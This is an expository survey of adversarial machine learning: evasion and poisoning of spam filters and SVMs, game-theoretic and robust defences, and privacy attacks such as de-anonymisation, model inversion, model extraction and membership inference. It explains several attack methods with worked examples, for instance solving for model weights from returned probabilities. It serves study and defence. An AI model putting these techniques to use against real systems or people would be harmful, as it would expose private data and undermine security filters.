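In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli wrote that the belief that nonlinear classifiers were robust had turned out to be wrong. The attack of early 2013 had in effect suited linear classifiers and was too simple for nonlinear ones. They concluded that a system's survival of an attack not aimed at it gives no meaningful information about how it will fare against a stronger, targeted attack. Šrndić and Laskov gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, but the attack used the model only to choose one harmless file, not to find which changes would lower the score of a particular malicious file.

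A gradient attack can also fail in a misleading way, as it did against the neural network before Biggio and colleagues added the mimicry term. Han and Rubinstein (2017) studied such failures against RBF SVMs in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, using two collections of handwritten digits and one of spam. If γ is large, each training example affects only a small area, leaving flat regions where the search stalls or even moves away from the boundary. In every case they found a threshold for γ, and reducing γ slightly below it sharply increased the attack's success rate.

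Han and Rubinstein proposed choosing γ above this threshold as a defence, and reported that this need not make the SVM less accurate. But they counted an attack as a failure if it had not succeeded within 30 steps, and a large γ mainly obstructs attackers who follow that model's own gradient. An attacker who trains a smoother surrogate model can follow its gradient instead. A designer would need to test the defence against such attacks too before relying on it.

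### How far optimised poisoning scales

The gradient method was harder to extend for poisoning than for evasion because a poisoning attacker has to update the model after every change to a training example, while evasion requires only the gradient of a finished model. By 2018, researchers had applied the two-level method to several other learners, including ridge regression and LASSO, both forms of linear regression. However, Biggio and Roli considered the original approach impractical for deep neural networks because it took too much computation and the gradient formulas became numerically unstable.

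Biggio and other researchers had developed an alternative called back-gradient poisoning. It works backwards through the training steps to calculate how a change in one example affected the result, instead of solving equations for the finished model. *Wild Patterns* illustrates it with a simple classifier for the digits 0, 4 and 9, trained on 200 clean images. Biggio and Roli described attempts so far to poison deep networks as preliminary. The early results therefore show that optimised examples can severely damage small models, but they are weak evidence about models trained on millions of examples, where a single example has far less influence and each retraining takes far more computation.

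## Defences against evasion and how they were tested

The usual defence against evasion was to retrain the filter after an attack, which Lowd and Meek found worked as long as the spammer kept using the same words. Other researchers tried to build classifiers that could withstand an attack before anyone had collected examples of it. Some calculated what a rational attacker would do and corrected for it. Others made sure that no small group of features could decide the label.

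### Costs on both sides

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which both players have costs. The filter's owner gains or loses an amount that depends on the label and the true class. In the experiments, a correct label was worth 1, a missed spam cost 1, and a blocked legitimate message cost 10, 100 or 1,000. With the lowest of these penalties, an ordinary naive Bayes filter should block a message only if

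P(spam) / P(legitimate) > (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5

With the higher penalties, the odds must exceed 50.5 or 500.5.

The owner also pays Vᵢ to measure feature i, and leaves a feature out if measuring it costs more than it contributes. Checking an email for a word costs almost nothing, so the spam experiments did not test this part of the model. Dalvi and colleagues expected it to matter in counter-terrorism, where measurements may require many staff and expensive equipment.

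The spammer pays Wᵢ to change feature i and receives a fixed reward for each message that gets through. He looks for the cheapest sufficient disguise:

minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) · δ(i, xᵢ′), subject to Σ gain(i, xᵢ′) · δ(i, xᵢ′) ≥ gap

Here δ(i, xᵢ′) is 1 if the spammer changes feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′ and 0 otherwise. The gain is how much that change lowers the score, and the gap is how far the original score lies above the threshold. Each feature can take only one new value. This is an integer program because each δ must be 0 or 1.

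The five-word filter from the first section gives "cheap pills" a score of 4, above its threshold of 0. Suppose adding a harmless word costs the spammer 1, misspelling "cheap" costs 3 and misspelling "pills" costs 4. Adding "meeting", "thesis" and "agenda" costs 3 and lowers the score to −0.5, and no cheaper combination gets the message past the filter. The spammer sends the disguised message if delivery is worth more than 3 to him, and otherwise leaves the message as it is.

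The general problem is NP-hard. But a computer can approximate the answer to any precision the spammer wants by rounding the scores to small steps and building up from the cheapest solutions for smaller gaps.

### Treating each message as a possible disguise

The adversary-aware filter runs this calculation in reverse. When a message x′ arrives, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into x′:

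P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(x | spam), for all x with A(x) = x′

A(x) is the spammer's best disguise for x, or x itself if he would leave it alone.

Suppose the combination "cheap, pills, meeting, thesis, agenda" appears in 1 in 10,000 messages, in both spam and legitimate mail. It then gives an ordinary filter little evidence of spam. But plain "cheap pills" appears in 1 in 50 spam messages, and the spammer would disguise all of those by adding the other three words. That makes the combination about 200 times as common in disguised spam as in legitimate mail, so the new filter blocks it.

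Checking every possible original would take the filter too long. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if x′ is the best disguise for some original, it is also the best disguise for any message that already contains some of the same changes. The filter can therefore start with originals that differ from x′ in only one feature. In practice, the filter worked well when it considered only those originals.

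They tested the filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters' worth of words, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the filters missed this many of the 481 spam messages:

| Attack | Ordinary naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
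|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The new filter almost completely undid the first two attacks. But it had a great advantage, because the simulated spammer followed exactly the procedure the filter was built to reverse.

The new filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages, none or one instead of two. Dalvi and colleagues explained that a spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate. This reasoning creates a serious weakness. The formula gives plain "cheap pills" zero probability of being spam, because a rational spammer would have disguised it, so a careless spammer who sends it anyway gets through. The table has no entry for the new filter against undisguised spam, the result a buyer would most want to see.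 Running the ordinary filter alongside would catch the plain message but would also bring back that filter's false positives.

### An uncertain opponent and further rounds

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the naive Bayes model. They also assumed that the spammer, believing that the filter takes no account of him, makes the best possible move. They listed incomplete information and imperfect attackers among the unsolved problems.

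Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, argued that such shared knowledge is unrealistic in security and that later game models had kept the assumption. Their defender represents the attacker's unknown costs and beliefs with probability distributions and simulates the attacker's best attack many times. The defender then weights each possible original message by the probability that the attacker would turn it into the message received. In Dalvi and colleagues' filter, that probability is always 0 or 1. If the defender instead allows a 20% chance that a spammer sends "cheap pills" undisguised, the plain message keeps a fifth of its original probability as spam, which may be enough to block it. But the defender has to choose the distributions, and a poor choice can also make the filter misclassify messages.

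Dalvi and colleagues analysed one move by each side, but they also simulated further rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and disguised his messages to beat that model. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels. This happened because harmless words that the spammer overused became signs of spam, so he switched to others, and the first words then became useful to him again.

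### Looking for an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Dalvi and colleagues proved that their game has one if every possible change either costs one unit or is impossible. Finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither player has. The number of strategies also grows extremely fast with the number of features. With five yes-or-no features, there are 32 possible messages and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to label them.

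In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton described a game in which the attacker moves first by transforming harmful items. The defender sees the result and trains the best classifier against it, so the attacker chooses the transformation that will be most profitable after the defender's reply. An equilibrium exists if the set of possible transformations is compact (roughly, bounded and including its limits) and the attacker's profit changes continuously with the transformation. Once the players reach it, neither gains by changing in a later round.

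Kantarcioglu and colleagues tested this only on simulated data with six features. The attacker scored 1 for each harmful item that got through, minus a penalty for how much the item had been changed. When both kinds of error counted equally, the attacker averaged 0.19 per item without any disguise. Disguising items without penalty raised this to 0.50, but even a modest penalty reduced it to 0.20. When blocking a harmless item counted ten times as much against the defender as missing a harmful one, 98% of harmful items got through if there was no penalty for disguise. Kantarcioglu and colleagues concluded that designers should choose features that are hard to change, such as the sender's network address, rather than words.

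In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) objected to models in which the attacker moves first, because a real attacker does not reveal his plans before the defender chooses a classifier. Such models do suit a filter that is retrained after each campaign, although the old filter still classifies the campaign's first messages.

Another version has both players move at once. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, gave conditions under which such a game has exactly one equilibrium. Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof, and Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, replaced it. At least one equilibrium exists under three conditions:

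1. Each player's loss is a smooth, convex function of the classifier's score.
2. Each player also pays a strongly convex penalty, the learner for large weights and the attacker for large changes to the data.
3. Each player's set of possible moves is compact and convex, so that any mixture of two permitted moves is also permitted.

The third condition does not hold for words, because an email either contains "pills" or doesn't. Allowing fractions of a word makes the filter somewhat more cautious than necessary.

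If the game has more than one equilibrium and the players aim for different ones, either may do arbitrarily badly. To guarantee a single equilibrium, Brückner and colleagues also required the two losses to have the same curvature and the two penalties to be strong enough in combination. In their version of logistic regression, with all messages weighted equally, the product of the two penalty strengths must be at least 1. If the attacker's is 8, the learner's must be at least 0.125. If the attacker can change messages easily and its penalty strength is only 0.5, the learner's must be at least 2. A learner who expects large changes therefore has to keep the weights small.

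In the 2011 model, the learner moves first and the attacker sees the classifier before responding. The model fits the case of a spammer who can probe the filter, and it doesn't require a unique equilibrium. In one version, the solution is an SVM with a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail, which leaves room for spam to move towards the boundary.

Brückner and Scheffer tested these models on four collections of real email in chronological order. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest messages and tested it on later mail, which in three collections covered several years. They compared each pair of filters at 20 points in time per collection, or 80 times in all, and counted the statistically significant differences. Their best learner-first filter beat an ordinary SVM 69 times and lost 6 times. It beat the simultaneous-move filter only 16 times and lost 14 times, so the order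 of moves mattered much less than allowing for an attacker at all.

This was a more realistic test than most, because real spammers had written the later mail. But they were not responding to these particular filters, and some of the change in the mail may have been unrelated to evasion. A mail service would also have more than 400 training messages and retrain during those years. The advantage shrank as the training sets grew. On the fourth collection, which covered only about three months, most of the methods performed about equally well.

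### Spreading reliance over many features

A simpler approach limits how much an attacker can gain by changing a few features, without predicting the exact changes. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score 4 or more, and a spam message with four suspicious words scores 8.

| Word weights | Score after deleting the strongest word | After two | After three | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
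| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Both filters give the original message the same score, so an ordinary test on that message can't tell them apart.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a classifier on the assumption that an adversary would delete the K most helpful features from every example. Its loss on each example is

loss = max(0, 1 − m + s)

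where m is how far the example lies on the correct side of the threshold and s is the total contribution of the K features that help most. The spam message above has m = 4 under both filters. With K = 1, the first has s = 5 and a loss of 2, while the second has s = 2 and no loss. Training therefore favours the even weights. The method has to keep track of possible deletions separately for each example, so 1,000 examples with 1,000 features require on the order of a million variables, compared with 2,000 for an ordinary SVM.

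One test of the method used pairs of handwritten digits, with 50 training images of each digit and up to 150 of the 784 pixels deleted from the test images. As more pixels were deleted, the method's error rate rose more slowly than that of an ordinary SVM. Another test used two spam collections, one of 4,601 messages with 57 features and the other of 5,000 messages with 185, with only 50 training messages at a time. On the first collection, the method beat the SVM even when no features were deleted. On the second, its advantage disappeared after 20 features were deleted, when both methods did no better than labelling every message legitimate.

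Globerson and Roweis designed their method for the worst possible deletions, but they tested it by deleting the digits' pixels at random. Random and worst-case deletions can have very different effects. Deleting one word at random defeats the filter with weights 5, 1, 1, 1 only a quarter of the time, but a spammer who knows the weights succeeds every time. With three random deletions, this uneven filter does better than the even one, which always fails, because it still blocks the message in the quarter of cases where the word with weight 5 survives. Globerson and Roweis also chose K using validation data with the same number of deletions as the test data, and a real defender would not know that number.

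*Feature Weighting for Improved Classifier Robustness* by Kołcz and Teo (2009) described a way to spread the weight in spam filters across more features with less computation. The method first trains an ordinary linear classifier to find which features it relies on most, then scales those features down and trains a second classifier. If "pills" now counts as 0.2 instead of 1, it would need a weight of 25 to contribute the 5 points it did before. The penalty on large weights discourages this, so the second classifier makes more use of other words. The method needs only two ordinary training runs, but it gives no guarantee for a stated number of deletions.

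Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments*, studied whether ensembles could produce the same effect. They trained many linear classifiers on random samples of the messages (bagging) or on random subsets of the features, then averaged them. Suppose half the classifiers can use "pills" and have weights of 5, 1, 1, 1, while the other half can't and have weights of 0, 3, 3, 3. Their average is 2.5, 2, 2, 2, and the spammer again has to delete three words.

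Biggio, Fumera and Roli took their results only as a sign that ensembles might be useful. An average of linear classifiers is itself a linear classifier, so the attacks described earlier still work on it, although the spammer has to change more words.

### Why small weights help

The usual penalty on large weights is called regularisation. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009) proved that for an SVM this penalty has the same effect as preparing for an adversary. Suppose the adversary can move the training examples by a total of c. If no linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly, minimising the worst possible loss is the same as minimising

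Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ · (w · xᵢ + b)) + c · ‖w‖*

The first part is the ordinary SVM loss, and ‖w‖* measures the size of the weights. Moving an example by a distance d can change its score by at most d · ‖w‖*. The adversary does the most damage by using the whole budget c on one example that already incurs a loss, which adds exactly c · ‖w‖* to the loss. Because the classes overlap, there is always such an example.

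The right measure of size depends on what the adversary can do:

| What limits the adversary | What the learner should keep small | Weights 5, 1, 1, 1 | Weights 2, 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes | Largest weight | 5 | 2 |
| Straight-line distance | Square root of the sum of squared weights | 5.3 | 4 |
| Largest change to any one feature | Sum of the weights, ignoring signs | 8 | 8 |

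Even weights work better against a spammer who can change only a few words, but they don't help against an attacker who can change every feature slightly, such as every pixel of an image. If this attacker lowers each of the four features by 0.1, both filters' scores fall by 0.8. To defend against him, the learner should keep the sum of the weights small, which often sets many of them to zero and leaves the filter relying on fewer features. A defence against one of these attackers can therefore make the classifier weaker against the other.

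The ordinary SVM penalty corresponds to the middle row. The theorem helps explain why Lowd and Meek's attacks needed more words after they had trained their maximum entropy filter to use smaller weights, although that filter was not an SVM. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a given message is safe. Its adversary has one budget for the whole training set, while a spammer can disguise every message he sends. A budget of 3,000 changes covers a spammer who removes three words from each of 1,000 messages, but it also covers an adversary who makes all 3,000 changes to one message. Training against that possibility may make the weights much smaller than necessary and reduce ordinary accuracy.

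### Random answers and limited feedback

Defenders can also make it harder for attackers to learn about the classifier. A randomised filter might block a borderline message 90% of the time and deliver it otherwise. An attacker searching for the boundary then has to send each query several times, because a single answer may be misleading. However, a spammer who sends a million copies gets about 100,000 of them delivered without searching. Legitimate messages near the boundary will also sometimes disappear. Randomisation therefore suits a system where a single failed attempt seriously harms the attacker, such as an intrusion detector, better than it suits a spam filter. According to Naveiro and colleagues, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) later looked for the best way to randomise a classifier.

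Defenders can also limit feedback by hiding the filter's numerical score and blocking remote images. This doesn't stop a spammer with an account at the same provider, or an attacker who has similar training data and can practise on a surrogate classifier.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In 2011, Huang and colleagues concluded that nobody had a proven defence against evasion. The proofs for the methods above addressed narrower questions, such as whether an equilibrium exists or which weights minimise a particular worst-case loss.

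Most of the experiments used a fixed attack, so they did not close this gap. The experimenter chose a disguise, or a number of features to delete, and compared the new classifier with an ordinary one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker starts from the finished defence and looks for the easiest way past it. Dalvi and colleagues came closest to testing this with their repeated game, but their spammer always treated the filter as a naive Bayes model and never tried sending undisguised spam. Researchers tested defences against poisoning, including RONI and ANTIDOTE, in much the same way.

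The filter with weights 2, 2, 2, 2 withstands the deletion of any two words, but if "thesis" has a weight of −5, the spammer can bring the score down to 3 by adding that one word. Globerson and Roweis's training would probably reduce this weakness, because it also deletes features from legitimate messages and so discourages reliance on a single harmless word, but they did not test it against an attacker who adds words. After 2013, gradient methods made such tests much easier to run on many kinds of classifier, and between 2016 and 2018 adaptive attacks broke a long series of published defences for neural networks.

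## Attacks that recover private data or copy the model

The first classifications of attacks did not include attacks on privacy, which can succeed even when every label is correct. Huang and colleagues added them in 2011 but discussed them separately, as different in kind from the other attacks.

A large literature on privacy already existed, but little of it concerned classifiers. Huang and colleagues listed the fields involved as security, databases, theory, machine learning and statistics. This work usually aimed to publish statistics about a group without revealing facts about its members. Meanwhile, researchers in biometrics, a field not on that list, had attacked systems that recognise faces and fingerprints. This separation probably helps explain why privacy entered the classification of attacks so late.

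### Rebuilding a database from noisy answers

In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied a database with one secret bit per person, such as whether the person has a certain disease. Anyone may ask how many people in a chosen group have the disease. Exact answers would let an attacker ask about a group with and without Alice and subtract to learn her bit, so the operator adds noise to every answer.

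A little noise is not enough, because an attacker can ask about every possible group and then look for any list of bits that fits all the answers to within the largest possible error, E. Suppose his list wrongly marks k people as healthy. The true number of ill people in that group is k, while his list implies 0. Both numbers are within E of the answer he received, so k is at most 2E. The same holds for the people he wrongly marks as ill, so his list contains at most 4E mistakes. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 25, he gets at least 99% of them right.

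Nobody could ask about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ groups, but Dinur and Nissim also gave an attack that needs far fewer queries. It recovers nearly the whole database if the noise grows more slowly than √n, where n is the number of people. For 10,000 people, √n is 100. Noise of that size hardly matters in a count of the whole database, but it would make a count of 50 people useless. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, this discovery led directly to differential privacy, the defence described below.

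### Finding a subscriber in the Netflix data

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered a million dollars for a better way to predict ratings. It removed the subscribers' names and told contestants that people probably couldn't reliably find even their own ratings, because it had released only a sample of the data and altered some of it.

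Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, considered an attacker who knows a few films that someone has rated, and roughly when. The attacker scores every record by how well it matches these facts, giving more weight to films with fewer ratings, so a film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. The attacker accepts the best match only if its score exceeds the second-best score by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

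A few facts are enough to identify a record because people's tastes overlap so little. If every other record matches less than 10% of the target's ratings, then on average fewer than about 0.005 wrong records (480,189 × 0.1⁸) will match eight of those ratings chosen at random. In tests on the real data, eight ratings identified 99% of records even when two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days identified 68%. Without dates, the attacker could still identify 84% if he knew six out of eight films outside the 500 most rated.

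Narayanan and Shmatikov then compared the data with public ratings by a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database. They found two strong matches, 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate. The private ratings of one of these subscribers suggested his political and religious views. Narayanan and Shmatikov called the comparison a proof of concept. Netflix did not confirm the matches, and the sample was too small to show how many subscribers an attacker could identify this way.

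Altering the ratings more heavily would have protected subscribers better but made the data less useful to contestants. Narayanan and Shmatikov checked two acquaintances' records and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed in one record and at most 5 of 229 in the other.

### Finding a person in pooled DNA

Publishing only averages seemed safer. Geneticists searching for inherited causes of disease often published how common each variant was among their participants, at hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed how someone who has a person's DNA profile could test whether that person was in the pool. At each position, they calculated

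D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

Y is the frequency of a variant in the person (0, 0.5 or 1), Pop its frequency in a reference population, and M its frequency in the pool. D is positive if the person is more similar to the pool than to the reference population.

Take a variant with a frequency of 0.3 in the population and 1 in the person. Adding this person to a pool of 1,000 raises the expected frequency there to about 0.3007, so D is about 0.0007. The pool's frequency varies by chance about 15 times as much as that, which makes a single position useless. But averaging over 50,000 independent positions reduces the chance variation by a factor of √50,000, or about 224, and the shift becomes clear. The test statistic is therefore

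T = mean of D / (standard deviation of D / √s)

where s is the number of positions.

Homer and colleagues mixed DNA from up to 231 people and identified everyone in the mixtures of more than 40 people, with no false positives. Their abstract mentions contributions below 0.1% of the DNA, but the smallest in their results was 0.15% to 0.25%. Identifying someone among the patients in a disease study reveals that they have the disease. *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* reports that the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, restricted access to allele frequencies from such studies after Homer and colleagues published their work.

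The test was less reliable than it looked. Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009), in *Needles in the Haystack*, pointed out that Homer and colleagues had tried it only on people who were in either the pool or the reference group. They repeated it with two pools of over 1,000 women each. It correctly assigned 2,083 of the 2,087 women in the pools, but it also placed 138 of 200 other women in one pool or the other, a false positive rate of 69% at a threshold that should have given 5%. The rate was so high because neighbouring positions in the genome are not independent, and even a slight difference in ancestry adds up over 481,382 positions. The averages did leak information, since the scores of participants and outsiders formed distinct groups, but it was difficult to know where to set the threshold.

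### Systems that leak through their answers

In all these cases, an operator had published data or statistics. *Inference Attacks* (Shmatikov, 2016) contrasted this with systems that release no data but leak information gradually through their outputs. Online shops leak information this way when they list items that customers also bought. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) showed that changes in these lists can reveal a customer's purchases.

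The attacker starts with some items he knows the target has bought, perhaps from public reviews, and watches the lists of similar items shown with them. When the target buys something new, the shop's software rates it as slightly more similar to each earlier purchase. If the new item appears or rises on several lists at about the same time, the target probably bought it. The attacker doesn't need to create accounts or buy anything. Calandrino and colleagues used public data from Amazon, Last.fm, LibraryThing and Hunch, and also tested a recommender they had built from the Netflix data. Other customers' purchases and delayed updates make the inference harder. Obscure items are probably the most revealing, because one purchase can change their lists.

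Biometric systems leak in a more direct way. A face recognition system stores a template, a compact numerical description of a face, and returns a score for how well a new image matches it. Several vendors claimed that nobody could recreate a face from a template. Adler (2003) did so without even reading the template:

1. The attacker submits an image of a face and notes the match score.
2. He changes the image slightly, using a pattern that captures a typical difference between faces.
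3. If the score rises, he keeps the change. Otherwise he discards it.
4. He repeats this until the score stops improving.

This method is called hill-climbing. Adler (2004) reported that for every image and every algorithm tested, the system accepted the rebuilt face with over 99.9% confidence. An attacker could use the rebuilt face to impersonate the person or learn what they look like. Encrypting the template doesn't help, because the attacker needs only the scores.

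BioAPI, an industry consortium, recommended reporting scores only in coarse steps, so that most small changes would leave the score the same. Adler (2004), in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, modified the attack to overcome this. Galbally (2009) reported that other researchers had used variants of hill-climbing against fingerprint systems, including one that compares prints on a smart card. It remained unclear whether an attacker could succeed if the system returned only "accepted" or "rejected". *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) showed that an attacker can, if able to submit enough templates of their own. The rebuilt faces passed the system more than 98% of the time.

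### Differential privacy

Huang and colleagues presented differential privacy, a definition that Cynthia Dwork had introduced in 2006, as the strongest available protection for training data. It applies to a mechanism M that uses some randomness to produce an output from a database. The output may be a statistic or the weights of a trained classifier. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one row, and for every possible output t,

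log [Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t)] ≤ ε

With ε = 0.1, no output can be more than e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely with one version of Alice's row as with another. An attacker who considers two versions equally likely can therefore become at most 52.5% sure of one of them after seeing the output. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε = 10 it is more than 99.99%, so a large ε guarantees very little privacy.

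The usual method adds random noise scaled to the largest effect one row can have on the result, divided by ε. One person changes a count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.1 the typical error is about 10. This is negligible in a count of a million people but not in a count of 20. Huang and colleagues described adding such noise to the weights of a linear SVM after training.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every row except Alice's. He could try each possible value of her row, simulate the outputs it would produce, and compare them with the real output, but for small ε the differences would be too slight to reveal which value is correct. He would do no better if he had written all the other rows himself, so the definition covers poisoning as well as queries.

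Each further output weakens the protection that differential privacy gives. A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 each may add up to ε = 10. Differential privacy accounts in this way for the kind of attack that Dinur and Nissim described. A guarantee that covers one row is also weaker for a person who contributed many rows. Huang and colleagues cited proofs, including one for SVMs, that high privacy and high accuracy are sometimes impossible together.

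Differential privacy does not stop anyone from drawing conclusions about Alice from general facts. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can apply the result to Alice whether or not she took part. Differential privacy also does not suit Adler's problem, because a face recognition system's answers must depend on one person's template. Huang and colleagues suspected that randomness might also help against attacks on integrity and availability, but they knew of few positive results.

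### Recovering data from a trained model

Researchers had already shown that hill-climbing could recover a stored face from a system's scores. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers developed more general attacks on trained models.

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's genes and background. An attacker who knows the patient's background and dose can try each possible genetic variant and see which one best explains the dose. They called this model inversion. Differential privacy could prevent it, but in simulated clinical trials the noise required raised patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death. Because the attack exploits a real connection between genes and dose, it can also work on patients whose records were never in the training data. It is debatable whether the model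 has leaked anything about its training data in such cases.

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) extended the idea to face recognition in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. The attacker knows a person's name and adjusts an image to maximize the model's confidence that it shows that person. Skilled crowd workers could use a recovered image to pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. The attack exposed individuals because each class in the model was one person. The same attack on a spam filter would produce something like a typical spam message, which wouldn't identify anyone.

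Model extraction copies the model itself. Huang and colleagues had defined privacy violations in terms of a system's users, but *Wild Patterns* also includes private information about the system, which covers this attack. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked services that let customers query a model for a fee. Many such models return a probability p, and for logistic regression

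log [p / (1 − p)] = w · x + b

where w contains the weights and b is a constant. Each query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation, and with enough equations he can solve for every weight. If a model with one feature returns 0.5 for x = 0 and 0.731 for x = 1, the left side is 0 and then 1, so b is 0 and w is 1. Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit classifier hosted by Amazon with 650 queries. Returning only labels makes extraction harder, but they showed that it can still work. A copy saves the attacker further query fees, and he can use it to prepare evasion attacks in private.

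Membership inference means determining whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data, much as Homer and colleagues had tested whether a person's DNA was in a pooled sample. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2017) exploited models' tendency to be more confident about examples they were trained on. The attacker trains several imitation models on similar data. Since he knows which records each one was trained on, he can train another classifier to distinguish the models' outputs on those records from their outputs on other records. He then applies this classifier to the real model's outputs. Against models trained on retail purchases, the attack's median accuracy was 94% with Google's training service and 74% with Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

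Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) criticised such figures in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* because average accuracy does not show whether an attacker can be sure about anyone. For example, in a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 outsiders, an attack that flags 550 members and 450 outsiders has an accuracy of 55%, but a flagged person is only 55% likely to be a member. Another attack flags only ten people, all of them members. Its accuracy is just 50.5%, but the attacker can be sure about those ten. Carlini and colleagues recommended measuring how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags very few outsiders, for example 0.1%. Many earlier attacks did poorly by this standard.

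Tests with equal numbers of members and outsiders also make an attack look more effective than it is. If only 1 in 1,000 of the people an attacker checks is a member, and the attack is right 94% of the time for both members and outsiders, only about 1.5% of the people it flags will be members.

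## Evidence from systems in use and from real attackers

The experiments described so far used simulated attackers. To learn about real attackers, researchers collected spam, tested products from the outside and questioned the people who ran them. Spam provides the longest record because the people trying to stop it receive samples of the attacks.

### How spammers' tricks changed

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues described the known attacks by spammers as evasion, not poisoning. Besides adding harmless words, spammers disguised suspicious ones using HTML, the code that formats a message. They could put an invisible comment in the middle of "free" or write its letters as numeric codes. The reader still saw "free", but a filter that read only the code did not find the word.

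Microsoft tracked these tricks in mail that Hotmail volunteers had labelled. In 2003, 5% of Hotmail's spam used numeric codes for letters. Legitimate mail hardly ever does this, so the trick was easy to detect, and by 2004 its share had fallen to 0%. Splitting words was harder to detect because spammers could do it in many ways, and its share rose from 7% to 15%. In a 2004 talk, Geoff Hulten of Microsoft reported that the average number of tricks per spam message had risen from 1.33 to 1.73 in about a year, according to conference notes published by Apache, the organisation behind the SpamAssassin filter.

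In 2003, Graham-Cumming predicted that spam would become simpler. In *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (2004), he said that this was happening, but more slowly than he had expected.

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb studied which spam tricks lasted by tracking how often each SpamAssassin test matched over about three years. Each test looks for one sign of spam. Irwin and Friedman repeated the study in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), using 169,274 messages from a personal mail server and a group of schools.

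| What happened to the trick | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| It persisted | 64 tests (13%) | 197 tests (31%) |
| It died out | 236 tests (48%) | 316 tests (51%) |
| It fluctuated or showed a mixed pattern | 195 tests (39%) | 111 tests (18%) |

In each study, about half the tricks died out, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, which could count a trick as having died out even if it had hardly ever appeared. The two studies also used different sets of tests, and Irwin and Friedman had less than a tenth as many messages per month.

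Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) examined how the filters had changed, which neither of those studies did. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, they ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The rules introduced in each version generally matched less spam after that version came out. The January 2007 version matched more rules than any other version for over 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

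Calais Guerra and colleagues concluded that spammers notice when filters detect a trick and then use it less. That is plausible, but programmers tend to write a rule when a trick is common, and a trick at its peak is likely to decline anyway. Hiding words in HTML, for instance, began to decline at the end of 2003, about half a year before SpamAssassin had a rule against it, although other filters may have detected it earlier. Illegal characters in the subject line became more common after SpamAssassin began to detect them in 2003, and declined only after 2008.

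Spammers also kept using old tricks. In 2010, the newest version of SpamAssassin was the best match for only about 60% of spam. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggested that some spammers were using outdated software or still believed the old methods worked.

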